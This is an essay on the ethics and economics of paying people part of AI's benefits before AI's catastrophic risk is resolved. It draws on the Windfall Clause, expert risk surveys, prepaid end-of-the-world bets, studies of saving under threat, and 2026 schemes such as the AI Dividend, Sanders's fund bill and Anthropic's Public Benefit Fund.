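# Paying people their share of AI's benefits before the catastrophic risk is settled

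## The proposal and the problem it answers

Early payment is a proposal in AI ethics and governance to give people part of their share of AI's benefits before anyone knows whether the technology will end in catastrophe. The reason for not waiting is that the good outcome may never come. Catastrophe here means that AI kills most or all people. The benefits are those of transformative AI, which would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many researchers think the same systems could bring either the benefits or the catastrophe, and hardly any of the people whose lives are at risk have a say in whether companies build them.

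Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, discuss what good policy would require if machines came to far outstrip human intelligence. They give the example of a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. She bears her share of the risk from building such machines, since a disaster on that scale would reach her as surely as it would reach the engineers. They argue that fairness therefore requires that she also receive a commensurate part of the benefits "if things turn out well", and they extend the claim to every human alive when the dangerous transition to such machines happens. The claim does not depend on a full theory of justice, because anyone who gives fairness some weight has reason to accept it, whatever their politics.

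The problem is that the girl bears the risk from the day someone builds the system, but she gets a return on it only if things turn out well. If they turn out badly, she and the people who might have paid her are dead, and the wealth that was to supply her share is never created.

Asking people first would be another way to make the risk fair. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who proposes to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a dangerous model would put at stake. But Häggström recognizes that individual consent is hard to apply here. If each person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, and any weaker rule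 would leave some people with no way to opt out. He looks instead to democratic consent, which would require elections fought over AI risk and voters who understand it, and he finds neither at present. Even if one country had both, people in other countries would have no vote. Compensation is meant for cases like these, where consent can't be obtained.

### Benefits that wait for a good outcome

The standard plan for sharing AI's gains is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked out in a 2020 report of the same name. An AI firm would voluntarily sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a historically unprecedented level, around 1% of the world's total output in a single year. In the report's illustrative schedule, the firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the slice from there to 1%, 20% on the slice from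 1% to 10%, and half of anything above that. A firm earning $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion for the year. The report considers a windfall unlikely but not implausible. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* proposes a fund that could pass such money on, in which everyone on earth would hold a share. It reports that in late 2024 the most profitable company was still several hundred billion dollars short of the 1% line.

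The Windfall Clause is a survival-contingent benefit, meaning that it exists only if the catastrophe does not happen. A later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), centres on a much larger benefit of the same kind. It supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them medicine good enough to hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching the system carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. At a risk of 50% the average is 700 years, but since either everyone gets the 1,400 or everyone gets none, all of the gain depends on survival.

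Bostrom adds that the best launch date differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable lose less by waiting for safer systems. The girl in the village has reason to wait because she is young, but if she is poor she also has reason to want an early launch. Any date the developers choose will be wrong for many people, who will face the risk on a schedule that suits others better.

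One practical reason plans of this sort pay late is that the money isn't there yet, so a payment today has to come out of today's economy. Bostrom and colleagues expect a successful transition to raise output so much that a small fraction of it could satisfy many human wants almost completely, which would make generosity cheap afterwards.

The risk is resolved when it becomes clear whether the catastrophe has happened or the world has avoided it. Early payments are made before that point, and late payments after it. Combining the two payment times with the two outcomes gives four possible cases.

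| When the payment arrives | Catastrophe avoided | Catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before the risk is resolved | Early payment | Early payment |
| After the risk is resolved | Windfall Clause, longer lives and other survival-contingent benefits | Nothing |

An early payment is a benefit that people can use before the risk is resolved. It fills both cells of the upper row because nobody can tell yet which column they are in. If the girl receives a hundred dollars this year, she has it whether the future turns out good or bad. A certificate that she may not sell or borrow against until 2060 belongs in the lower row, even if it reaches her tomorrow, because she cannot use it before the risk is resolved. Her spending window is the time between when she receives the money and when the risk is resolved.

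The table needs two qualifications. First, the Windfall Clause depends on profits and contains no test of safety, so a firm might conceivably reach the profit threshold before the risk was settled, and its payment would then count as early. O'Keefe and colleagues also want firms to pay small sums before their profits reach the higher brackets, partly to prove that the payment system works. In the 2060 example, the 1% slice yields about $24 billion, or three dollars for each of today's eight billion people. The steep rates apply only at profits that O'Keefe and colleagues associate with AI able to replace most human labour, which is the kind of AI people fear. Second, the cell marked "nothing" is strictly true only if everyone dies. After a catastrophe that left survivors, any institution that remained could still pay them.

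### Compensation for a risk, and when it falls due

Bostrom and colleagues draw a general rule from the girl's case, which they call the Risk Compensation Principle. Under this principle, policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activity. The compensation is for the chance of injury, whether or not the injury follows. They press the point hardest for cases where full compensation after the event is impossible or would not come, such as when the victim has died or the culprit lacks enough money or insurance. Both problems would arise in a catastrophe caused by AI.

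Ex post compensation is paid to a person after they have suffered harm, as when a driver hits a cyclist and the insurer pays the hospital bill. Ex ante compensation is payment for exposure to a risk, made before anyone knows who will suffer. Full compensation, on the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition, leaves a person no worse off than if the harmful or risky act had not been done. GovAI's *The Windfall Clause*, a summary of the proposal from the research group behind it, describes the clause as an "ex ante commitment". The term can mislead, because only the promise is made in advance. The money would come later, and only if firms still existed and made profits.

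The Risk Compensation Principle does not specify when people should be paid. Because the victims it covers would be dead afterwards, it seems to require payment beforehand. But the passage it is based on refers to benefits if things go well, and a promise of such benefits does improve a person's prospects.

Suppose a trawler owner sends a crew into waters where each deckhand has a 5% chance of drowning. The owner can pay each of them $1,000 before the boat sails or $1,053 when they return. The two offers have the same expected value at departure, since 95% of $1,053 is about $1,000. In general, if the chance of death is *p*, a payment of *E* beforehand equals a payment of *E*/(1 − *p*) to those who come back. At a 10% risk, the late payment need be only 11% larger to match the early one. If early payment has a special advantage, then, it is not in expected money but in what happens to a deckhand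 who drowns, who receives $1,000 under the first offer and nothing under the second. The whole proposal depends on whether that difference matters morally, and how much.

Bostrom and colleagues warn that their principle, applied carelessly, would discourage risks that society ought to want, including much experimentation and innovation. Their reasoning concerns externalities, the costs and benefits that an activity brings to people who have no part in it. An inventor who must pay strangers for every risk to them, but collects nothing for the good the invention does them, can have worse incentives than one who neither pays for the risks nor earns from the benefits. This matters for AI because the possible benefits to strangers are so large. If Bostrom's 1,400 years are anywhere near right, the developers would be creating far more value than they could ever charge for. They may still owe the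 girl something, but a payment high enough to stop all development would amount to a ban, and a sensible scheme would have to count what she stands to gain as well as what she stands to lose.

### How likely the catastrophe is

Nobody owes anyone compensation for a negligible risk. Häggström gives the example of a 1 in 10³⁰ chance, which is smaller than the chance that someone crossing a street sets off events leading to global disaster. Estimates of the catastrophic risk from AI differ widely, but they are far higher than that.

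The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how likely a panel of AI experts, surveyed in May and June 2026, thought it was that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress is slow, so that by 2030 AI is no more than a capable assistant, their median estimate is 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work, the median is 10%. The timing of the risk also matters to anyone planning a payment. In the rapid case, the median estimates are 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, so about half of the estimated risk through 2100 comes after 2050.

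That threshold is lower than the one used here. An event that kills 10% of humanity leaves most people alive, and some of them could still receive something afterwards. Any event that kills most people also kills more than a tenth of them, so the panel's figures are best read as an upper limit on the probability its members would give the worse outcome.

In a differently worded survey in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. A mean three times the median indicates that a minority gave very high numbers. The median does not seem to be an accident of phrasing. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that three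 of four versions of the question produced a median of 5% and the other produced 10%.

Some of the people closest to the work give higher estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate is for a worse outcome than the forecasting panel considered, over a much shorter time. People who choose such jobs may well be those who were already most worried. This kind of selection can be strong. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of about 50% when asked a version of the 2023 question before the event began.

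A single percentage also obscures the fact that people would face the risk repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying a figure like that to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. A payment based on the risk of one release would therefore leave people uncompensated for the next.

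### The argument and the objections to it

The case for early payment can now be set out in steps.

1. Building advanced AI exposes everyone alive to a real risk of death, and almost none of them have agreed to it.
2. Fairness requires those who impose such a risk to give the people they expose something in return.
3. If the catastrophe happens, the dead can receive nothing afterwards, and benefits that depend on survival never arrive.
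4. For the people whom the catastrophe would kill, then, the only possible return is one they can use before the risk is resolved.
5. Nobody can pick those people out in advance, so the return has to go to everyone the project puts at risk.
6. Fairness therefore gives a reason to pay people at least part of their share of AI's benefits early.

There are three main objections to the proposal. The first is that the sums anyone could pay now may be too small to count as a return on a risk of death. The second is that the payment would act as an inducement, meaning that its purpose or effect would be to get people to accept what they would otherwise refuse. The third is that no payment can offset death, however large or early. Nozick's remarks on injuries beyond compensation raise the same doubt.

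## What an early payment gives to someone who is later harmed

An early payment reaches even people who later die in the catastrophe, but they benefit only from what they do with the money beforehand.

People can benefit from money without buying anything. A person who pays off a debt may sleep better from that night on, and one who gives the money to her brother for a van benefits if she cares about him. Even savings bring some comfort, because their owner worries less about losing her job. But most of the value of savings lies in what they will buy later, and a catastrophe that kills everyone destroys that value because no one is left to spend or inherit the money. By contrast, if the deckhand on the trawler banks his $1,000 and drowns in an ordinary accident, his children inherit it, and providing for them may be why he took the job.

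Suppose Marta and Jonas each receive $10,000 five years before the risk is resolved. Marta spends hers over those five years on a better flat and visits to her sister. Jonas puts his into a retirement fund that earns 5% a year above inflation.

| | Catastrophe in year five | Catastrophe avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Marta spends the money | Five years of a better flat and more visits | The same five years, and no savings |
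| Jonas saves the money | Some peace of mind | $12,763 in year five, or $33,864 if he retires after 25 years |

The payer treated Marta and Jonas equally, since both received the same sum on the same day. But if the catastrophe happens, Marta will have benefited a lot from her payment and Jonas very little, because by saving his he made its benefit depend on his survival.

Jonas need not have made a mistake. His fund grows by about 28% in five years, so if he values a dollar's worth of spending equally whenever it comes, saving is the better choice unless the chance of catastrophe is above roughly 22%. Most people would rather spread their spending over their lives than put it all where the return is highest. Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of a person's yearly spending adds the same amount to her well-being. Take someone like that who can borrow and save freely,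 who will live 40 more years if there is no catastrophe, and who faces the whole risk at the end of year five. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the fraction of any extra money she spends inside the window is

5 / (5 + 35 × (1 − *p*)).

The 5 stands for the years she is sure to have, and the 35 for the years after, weighted by her chance of reaching them. Out of $10,000, she would spend $1,250 in the window if there were no risk, about $1,370 at a risk of 10%, $2,220 at 50% and $5,880 at 90%. So at the risk levels most surveyed experts give, a patient planner would leave more than four-fifths of her early payment unspent, and a catastrophe would destroy it. Many people are less patient, and people who can't borrow against future earnings would probably spend much more of it at once.

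Whether a recipient should spend or save the payment also depends on what she expects life to be like if catastrophe is avoided. If she expects the abundance that some researchers predict, she has a reason to spend an extra $10,000 now, however likely she thinks catastrophe is, because the money would hardly matter to her later. If she expects to lose her job to AI while other people collect the gains, she has a reason to save it.

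### Bets that pay the pessimist first

People have already used early payments to bet on the end of the world. An ordinary bet can't work, because a pessimist who was right would be dead before he could collect. Instead, the optimist pays first, and the pessimist pays back more if the world survives.

The best-known case is a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will kill everyone. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that does not share human aims has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan notes that Yudkowsky gains from having the $100 early even if he is right about the end of the world.

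Caplan regards the deal mainly as a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates will stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 becomes $200 over the thirteen years. In the comments on Caplan's original post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan. Yudkowsky wrote there that the bet did not necessarily express a strong view about 2030, so the odds are not a reliable guide to his forecast. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he half-jokingly wanted Caplan to bet on the world's survival.

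*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet with steeper terms. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250, which he calls "extra spending money during the Last Days", in return for $500 plus inflation on the same date in 2030. The money doubles in less than four years, so Colbourn is in effect borrowing at about 19% a year or more.

Colbourn had used an earlier advance differently. In 2024 he took a bet with a donor to animal charities who thought extinction very unlikely. The donor put up €10,000, and Colbourn owes €20,000 plus inflation if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn gave the €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI systems. He thought it would do more good there in 2024 than nearly twice as much would at the end of 2027. Although he believes in the danger strongly enough to borrow against it, he spent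 the money on prevention rather than enjoyment.

Critics of prepaid bets say that a pessimist who is right has too little time left for the money to do him much good. If he is careful, he may not be able to spend it at all, because he has to keep enough in reserve to pay back double. One suggested fix is to let him repay a year after the deadline if he loses, so that he can spend everything beforehand and then earn the repayment. That looks a lot like moving the due date, and it helps only people who can earn the sum in a year.

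Another suggestion is to bet on events that make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres, so that a pessimist who wins has time to spend the money. This makes sense for a gambler but would be useless as compensation, because it pays people in the futures where they are more likely to live.

A payment that the recipient never has to repay avoids the problem of reserves. Suppose Priya takes $10,000 on the terms of Caplan's bets and spends it just as Marta did. The two women end up in the same position if the catastrophe happens, but if it doesn't, Priya owes $20,000 and Marta owes nothing. Priya's bet gives her money now by taking it from a future in which she is alive, while Marta's payment adds to what she has in either future. Bets are also available only to people who believe in the danger and whom somebody trusts to repay. Colbourn has said that banks won't lend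 to him, despite his assets, because his income is small and irregular. Most of the world's poor would have much less to offer a lender.

The objection that people would have too little time to use the money also applies to payments they keep, but its strength depends on when a catastrophe would happen, which nobody knows. Someone who expects one by 2030 expects about three years to use the money. But even in the forecasting panel's rapid case, much of the risk comes after 2050, and people who died then would have had more than two decades to use a payment made today.

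### Whether people spend sooner when they expect to die

Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer (someone who expects AI to end in disaster) who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He thinks doomers obviously would borrow if they took their own view seriously. Whether the planner in the earlier calculation would borrow depends on how likely she thinks the disaster is. At a risk of 10%, she would raise her spending in the window by about a tenth, which other people might not notice. At 50%, she would raise it by almost four-fifths, which most people could do only by borrowing heavily. So Caplan has a point about people who think the odds are close to even. But people in general may not act on a grave risk until they feel certain of it, even if they sincerely believe in it.

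One way to check is to study people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system that usually begins around the age of 40. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A blood test shows whether they have, but few people at risk take it. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011) used a study that followed 1,001 at-risk people in the United States and Canada for up to ten years. None had taken the test when they joined. They periodically filled in a questionnaire about events in the past year, such as marriage, retirement and major changes in their finances.

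People who had become certain, from a test or early symptoms, that they carried the gene were more likely to report a major financial change than people who were certain they did not carry it. The gap was 16 percentage points, or 13 after adjusting for age, sex and education. Across the whole sample, 39% reported such a change. Known carriers were also 12 to 17 percentage points more likely to report changes in their recreation. These results fit the idea that people who expect a short life change how they live.

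In their financial behavior, people who were still uncertain were indistinguishable from people who knew they were free of the disease, even though many had a roughly even or higher risk. This was true even of those whose symptoms were so marked that their chance of carrying the gene was about 98%. Many did not accept how high their risk was. Among untested people whose examiners saw unmistakable signs of the disease, the average estimate of their own risk was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

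The financial result is weaker than it looks. The questionnaire asked about a "major change in financial status" and about borrowing, so people could answer yes because they had spent their savings, lost their income or begun putting money aside for nursing care. Oster and colleagues also warn that only a small group knew their status. The volunteers were two-thirds women and unusually well educated.

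*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013), a later study by the same researchers, looked at education, which is like saving because people pay for it early and get much of the return late. People with the mutation completed less education and job training than people who had started with the same risk but turned out not to have it. A 10% shorter life expectancy was associated with a roughly 10% lower rate of college attendance. This is firmer evidence that a shorter horizon discourages long-term investment, but the study didn't measure what these people would have done with a cheque.

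The clearest case of people acting on an expected catastrophe comes from followers of Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California who announced that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011. In the two weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, offered 23 of his followers a choice between $5 at once and larger sums in four weeks, after the predicted date. They made the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also believe in a coming Judgment Day but did not accept Camping's date. Each person had either a 6% or a 50% chance of actually being paid what they chose.

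The median Adventist wanted $7 to wait, while 22 of the 23 Camping followers would not wait for any sum below $500. If those 22 were otherwise as impatient as the Adventists, they must have put the chance of the world ending at 98.6% or more. Several followers told the researchers that they were running down their bank accounts or making similar decisions. The sample is tiny, the sums were small, and preferring to be paid early isn't the same as spending the money. Still, the followers acted on their belief that money was about to lose its value, and it would be hard to find people more convinced of this, since they were certain the world would end and had a date for it.

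Fear of nuclear war is a better match for fear of AI, because it is widespread and the feared disaster is uncertain and has no date. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war in the next ten years at 50% or higher. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, the economist Joel Slemrod (1986) proposed that such a threat makes people plan less far ahead and less willing to put off spending. An earlier version of this work, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982), used measures of the threat such as the Doomsday Clock, on which atomic scientists show how close they think the world is to disaster, and found that Americans saved less when the threat was higher. Slemrod did not regard the tests as conclusive, and many other things about the economy changed over the same decades.

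Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared nineteen rich countries in 1981–84 and found that a 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. This estimate is too large to take at face value. If the increase means ten more people in every hundred, and only those ten changed their behaviour, each would have had to cut saving by about 41% of income. The estimate makes more sense if everyone else was more worried too, or if the fearful countries differed in some way that Slemrod's controls missed, which is hard to rule out with only nineteen countries.

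A third approach compared individuals. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) used American telephone surveys from April and October 1990. They found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving and more likely to be spending beyond their income. The link survived controls for many demographic, economic and psychological traits. This partly answers the worry about countries, though a gloomy person might both fear war and save little for reasons no survey captures.

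The two bodies of evidence conflict on the most relevant group, people who think a catastrophe is possible but far from certain. In the Huntington's study, such people behaved as if nothing were wrong, while in the nuclear studies they saved less. An advantage of the Huntington's study is that doctors could estimate each person's actual risk, which was far higher than the typical expert estimate for AI. If people can ignore a risk of 50% or more to their own health, most recipients of an early payment will probably spend it about as fast as any other windfall. A payer who wants future victims to benefit from the money shouldn't assume that fear will make them spend it sooner.

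### Who can use the money in time

An equal payment to everyone would therefore give very unequal benefits to those who died. Children would benefit least, even though they would lose the most years of life. A six-year-old can't spend $10,000 herself. If her parents put it in an account that opens when she turns 18 and a catastrophe kills her in five years, she never gets to use it. She benefits only from what adults spend on her before then, such as food, a warmer bedroom or a trip to the sea. She may enjoy a school her parents pay for, but most of what they are buying is a career she won't have. Children born after the payment get nothing unless someone pays again.

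Old people have little reason to keep money for their own distant future. An 85-year-old may not expect to outlive the five-year window, so a risk at the end of it hardly affects her plans. She may be too frail to enjoy much of what money buys, although help at home could be worth a great deal to her. Old people often save to leave something to their grandchildren, but a catastrophe that kills everyone would defeat that purpose.

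The very poor can usually use money at once. Under the earlier assumption about well-being, an extra $1,000 does about 35 times as much for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone living on $50,000. Some of what the poor buy also helps them both immediately and for years afterward. A tin roof may last twenty years, and it keeps the rain out from the first night. A cow gives milk in the first week. But practical obstacles can reduce the benefit. If a woman has no bank account and a long-standing debt to a moneylender, the payment may go straight to him. She is still better off without the debt, but by less than if she could choose how to use the money. Early payments would also keep alive some people who would otherwise die of poverty, which is a different kind of benefit from comfort.

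Saving the money makes sense to people who don't believe in the risk, but if they are wrong, they lose it along with everything else. One could argue that the payer has still compensated them, because compensation consists in the opportunity to use the money, whether or not they take it. Similarly, an employer has paid a worker even if he leaves his wages in the bank.

That seems right for someone who has looked at the evidence and decided the danger is remote. It's much less convincing for the girl in the Azerbaijani village, who has never heard of AI, or for people who doubt the danger because companies have assured them the technology is safe. They are saving for a future that the payer has more reason to doubt than they do. An engineer who works on the systems can judge how much of the payment to spend and how soon, but people with no part in the project may not know there's a decision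 to make. A payer who relies on the opportunity view owes recipients at least an honest account of the risk along with the money.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

If some people survive the catastrophe, saving is no longer a complete loss. Suppose it kills 60% of people at random and Jonas's retirement fund keeps a fifth of its value. He has a 40% chance of surviving to claim about $2,550, so the fund's expected value to him is roughly $1,000. If he dies, his daughter may live and inherit it, much as the deckhand's children would.

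How much a saver keeps depends on what he saved. A pension depends on companies and courts that may no longer function. Land, tools, stored food and a knowledge of nursing would hold their value better, and might even become more valuable, since survivors would badly need them. In a milder disaster that killed a tenth of the population, banks and governments might well keep running, and most savings could lose only a moderate amount of their value.

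In these cases Jonas can end up better off than Marta. If both survive, she faces a ruined economy with no savings, while he has a reserve that may be small but could feed him for a winter. Spending everything before the risk is resolved therefore makes sense only for people who expect to die if things go wrong. People who think they would probably survive should keep part of the payment, preferably in things they can use themselves.

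Survivors fare worse with the bets. Under Caplan and Yudkowsky's terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. If AI killed 99% of humanity in 2029 and Yudkowsky survived, he would owe Caplan, or Caplan's heirs, $200 adjusted for inflation.

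## Forms of early payment and who would fund them

A payer could give people cash, dividends from a public fund, shares in AI companies or free services. These differ in when people can use them, whether they depend on survival, and who in the world gets them.

| Form | When the holder can use it | Whether it depends on survival | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | At once | No, once it has arrived | Anyone the payer can reach |
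| Dividends from a public fund | Each time the fund pays | Only the dividends still to come | Usually citizens of the country that owns the fund |
| Shares | When she may sell, or when the company pays a dividend | Yes, until she sells | People who can trade, or who have someone to sell for them |
| Free services | As soon as the service runs | Only services promised for later | People near the clinic, or with the right device |

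The girl in the Azerbaijani village could receive cash by phone or from an aid worker. She would need a brokerage account to sell a share, and a device and electricity to use a free AI tutor.

Some proposals fall between these forms. In *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI*, Thubron recounts Altman's 2024 suggestion that everyone should get a slice of the computing power behind a future model, to use, resell or give away. This would be almost as good as cash if people could resell their slice now, but only a promise if they had to wait for the model.

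Most people who design such schemes are worried about how people will live if AI takes their jobs, not about whether they benefit before a possible catastrophe. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare cash payments, free services, public funds and grants of capital for a world in which AI and robots do most of the work. They note that a government might stop people from selling the capital it gives them, or from borrowing against future cash payments, so that nobody ends up destitute. Those rules protect people who live a long time, but they remove most of the benefit for people who die in a catastrophe. Cash avoids this conflict because a recipient who wants capital can buy it, whereas one who holds capital she may not sell can't use it to buy food.

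### What the schemes of 2026 would pay

Four current schemes show how these forms work in practice. They are meant to help displaced workers, spread wealth and control more widely, fund public causes or build up children's savings. None is offered as compensation for the risk of extinction.

The smallest of them, the AI Dividend, is the closest to an early payment. Two nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, run the program, which gives $1,000 a month for a year, with no conditions, to workers who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. It started in March 2026 with a planned first group of 25 to 50 people. Thubron reports that the organizers started with $300,000, enough to pay 25 people for the year. They hoped to distribute $3 million during 2026, enough for 250 people for a year, by pressing AI companies to contribute. According to Qubit's *Egy új programban havi ezer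 dollárt kapnak* (2026), they also want to use the results as evidence for policymakers. Recipients can spend each payment the day it arrives, but only those still alive in the twelfth month will receive the last one.

Altman's own experiment gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 people $50. The larger payments let people spend more on basics such as food and housing, but did not significantly improve their physical health or long-term financial stability. That result is disappointing for anyone hoping to lift people out of poverty for good, but it matters less for early payment, because people who die in the catastrophe would still have had better food and housing while they were alive. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. A reporter who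 followed recipients found them buying "little things" that made a large difference to their year.

The largest scheme is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. The stock would go into a public fund, which Sanders values at about $7 trillion. A yearly payout of 5% would be $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American, or about $44 a person if it were divided among everyone in the world. The bill would also let the government spend the money on health care, education and housing.

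Sanders says he wants to share the wealth that AI companies built on humanity's collective knowledge, and to give the public a say. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares, and the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* reserves one seat for an expert in AI safety. Sanders says in the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that Americans must have "the ability to slow it down". That would give them some power over the risk, which is different from being paid for bearing it. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. In June, Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

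Alaska offers a precedent for the payout, but not for the tax. Its public fund, which holds over $89 billion, paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that Alaska built its fund from revenue on resources the state already controlled. Sanders would have to take the stock from people who own it now.

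Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and gave it 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts their value at about $74 billion on 23 November, a few days after Anthropic's initial public offering. Its board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a set baseline. Anthropic wants the fund to support the public good and names AI's effect on jobs as one concern. It "might explore" large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. It has not said which populations, or when.

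Nobody outside Anthropic receives anything they can use until the fund pays out. If the fund sold every share it holds at the November price and divided the money equally, each person on earth would get about nine dollars. It couldn't get that price for all its shares at once, because the sale would be nearly as big as the IPO, in which Anthropic sold 980 million shares.

Elon Musk recommended that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public instead. His own promise has grown since October, and he and SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, now say they will give every American child two SpaceX shares, one from the company and one from Musk. The two shares would be worth about $255, according to BOL News' *Musk pledges SpaceX shares as Trump accounts top 70 million*. The company's share is due in December 2026 and Musk's after June 2027, when he becomes free to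 transfer his stock. The transfers still need some approvals. SpaceX says it wants to extend ownership to the next generation "for their long-term benefit".

SpaceX will put its shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts that the US government has opened for about 70 million children. A child can't draw on the account until she turns 18. The same kind of arrangement failed the six-year-old who died before her savings account opened. A 17-year-old may have the money in a year, but a newborn must wait until 2044. Eastern Eye's *Trump Accounts* reports that it is unclear whether Musk's personal share will go through the accounts too. If that share came without the age restriction, a family could sell it for the child's benefit straight away.

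Parents can partly get around the restriction. If they were going to save $255 for their daughter anyway, they can spend that money on her this year and let the shares replace the savings. Parents who had nothing to save can't do this, so the families who most need the money would benefit least from it before a catastrophe.

### How a share turns later profits into money now

A share is a claim on part of a company's profits for as long as the company lasts. Most of an AI company's value lies in future profits, which a catastrophe would wipe out. But a shareholder can sell the share without waiting for those profits, to someone who expects to collect them.

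Suppose Marta receives one share instead of cash. It will be worth $200 in ten years if the world avoids catastrophe, and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who wants a return of 7% a year and sees no risk of catastrophe would pay about $102 for it today. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, he would multiply that price by 0.9 and pay at most $92. At 50%, he would pay only $51.

Marta thinks the catastrophe is as likely as not, so by the same calculation the share is worth $51 to her. Jonas puts the risk at 10% and buys her share for $80. Both are pleased with the deal. If the catastrophe happens, Jonas loses his $80, which Marta will already have spent. If it doesn't, he has a share worth $200.

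Marta has made much the same trade as the pessimists who bet with Caplan, except that she owes nothing later. She gets paid early for a benefit that depends on survival, and Jonas takes on the risk. The risk still reduces what she receives, because Jonas factors his estimate of it into the price. A buyer can accept that the danger is real, as long as they rate it lower than she does or care less about having money soon.

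Market prices may reflect the danger less than this example suggests. If Jonas didn't buy the share, he would probably keep his $80 in the bank, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would make that worthless too. The danger gives him a reason to spend more and save less, but no reason to prefer the bank to the share. It would lower share prices noticeably only if many people saved less because of it. A disaster with survivors is different, since bank deposits might outlast AI companies.

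Anthropic's IPO is an example. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies did not develop it responsibly. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the marketed range of $70 to $78. They may have thought the risk small, or they may have reasoned like Jonas and seen no safer place for their savings. Either way, someone who wants to sell gets a high price for a claim she may regard as doubtful.

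### What a lock-up takes away

All this depends on Marta being free to sell. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that companies use lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell shares for a fixed period, to keep insiders from selling too many shares at once after an IPO. If Marta's share came with a five-year lock-up and the catastrophe happened in year five, Jonas could never have bought it from her. She would have seen its value rise on a statement and perhaps had some peace of mind. She might try to borrow against the share, but a lender would want a discount, and the agreement might forbid that too.

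The harm from a lock-up depends on its length. Most holders of Anthropic's existing shares must wait up to 180 days, and its founders up to a year. If the danger is spread over decades, as the forecasting panel's estimates suggest, a six-month delay takes away very little of the time recipients have to spend the money. Under the Trump Accounts' rule, a child can lose 18 years of that time.

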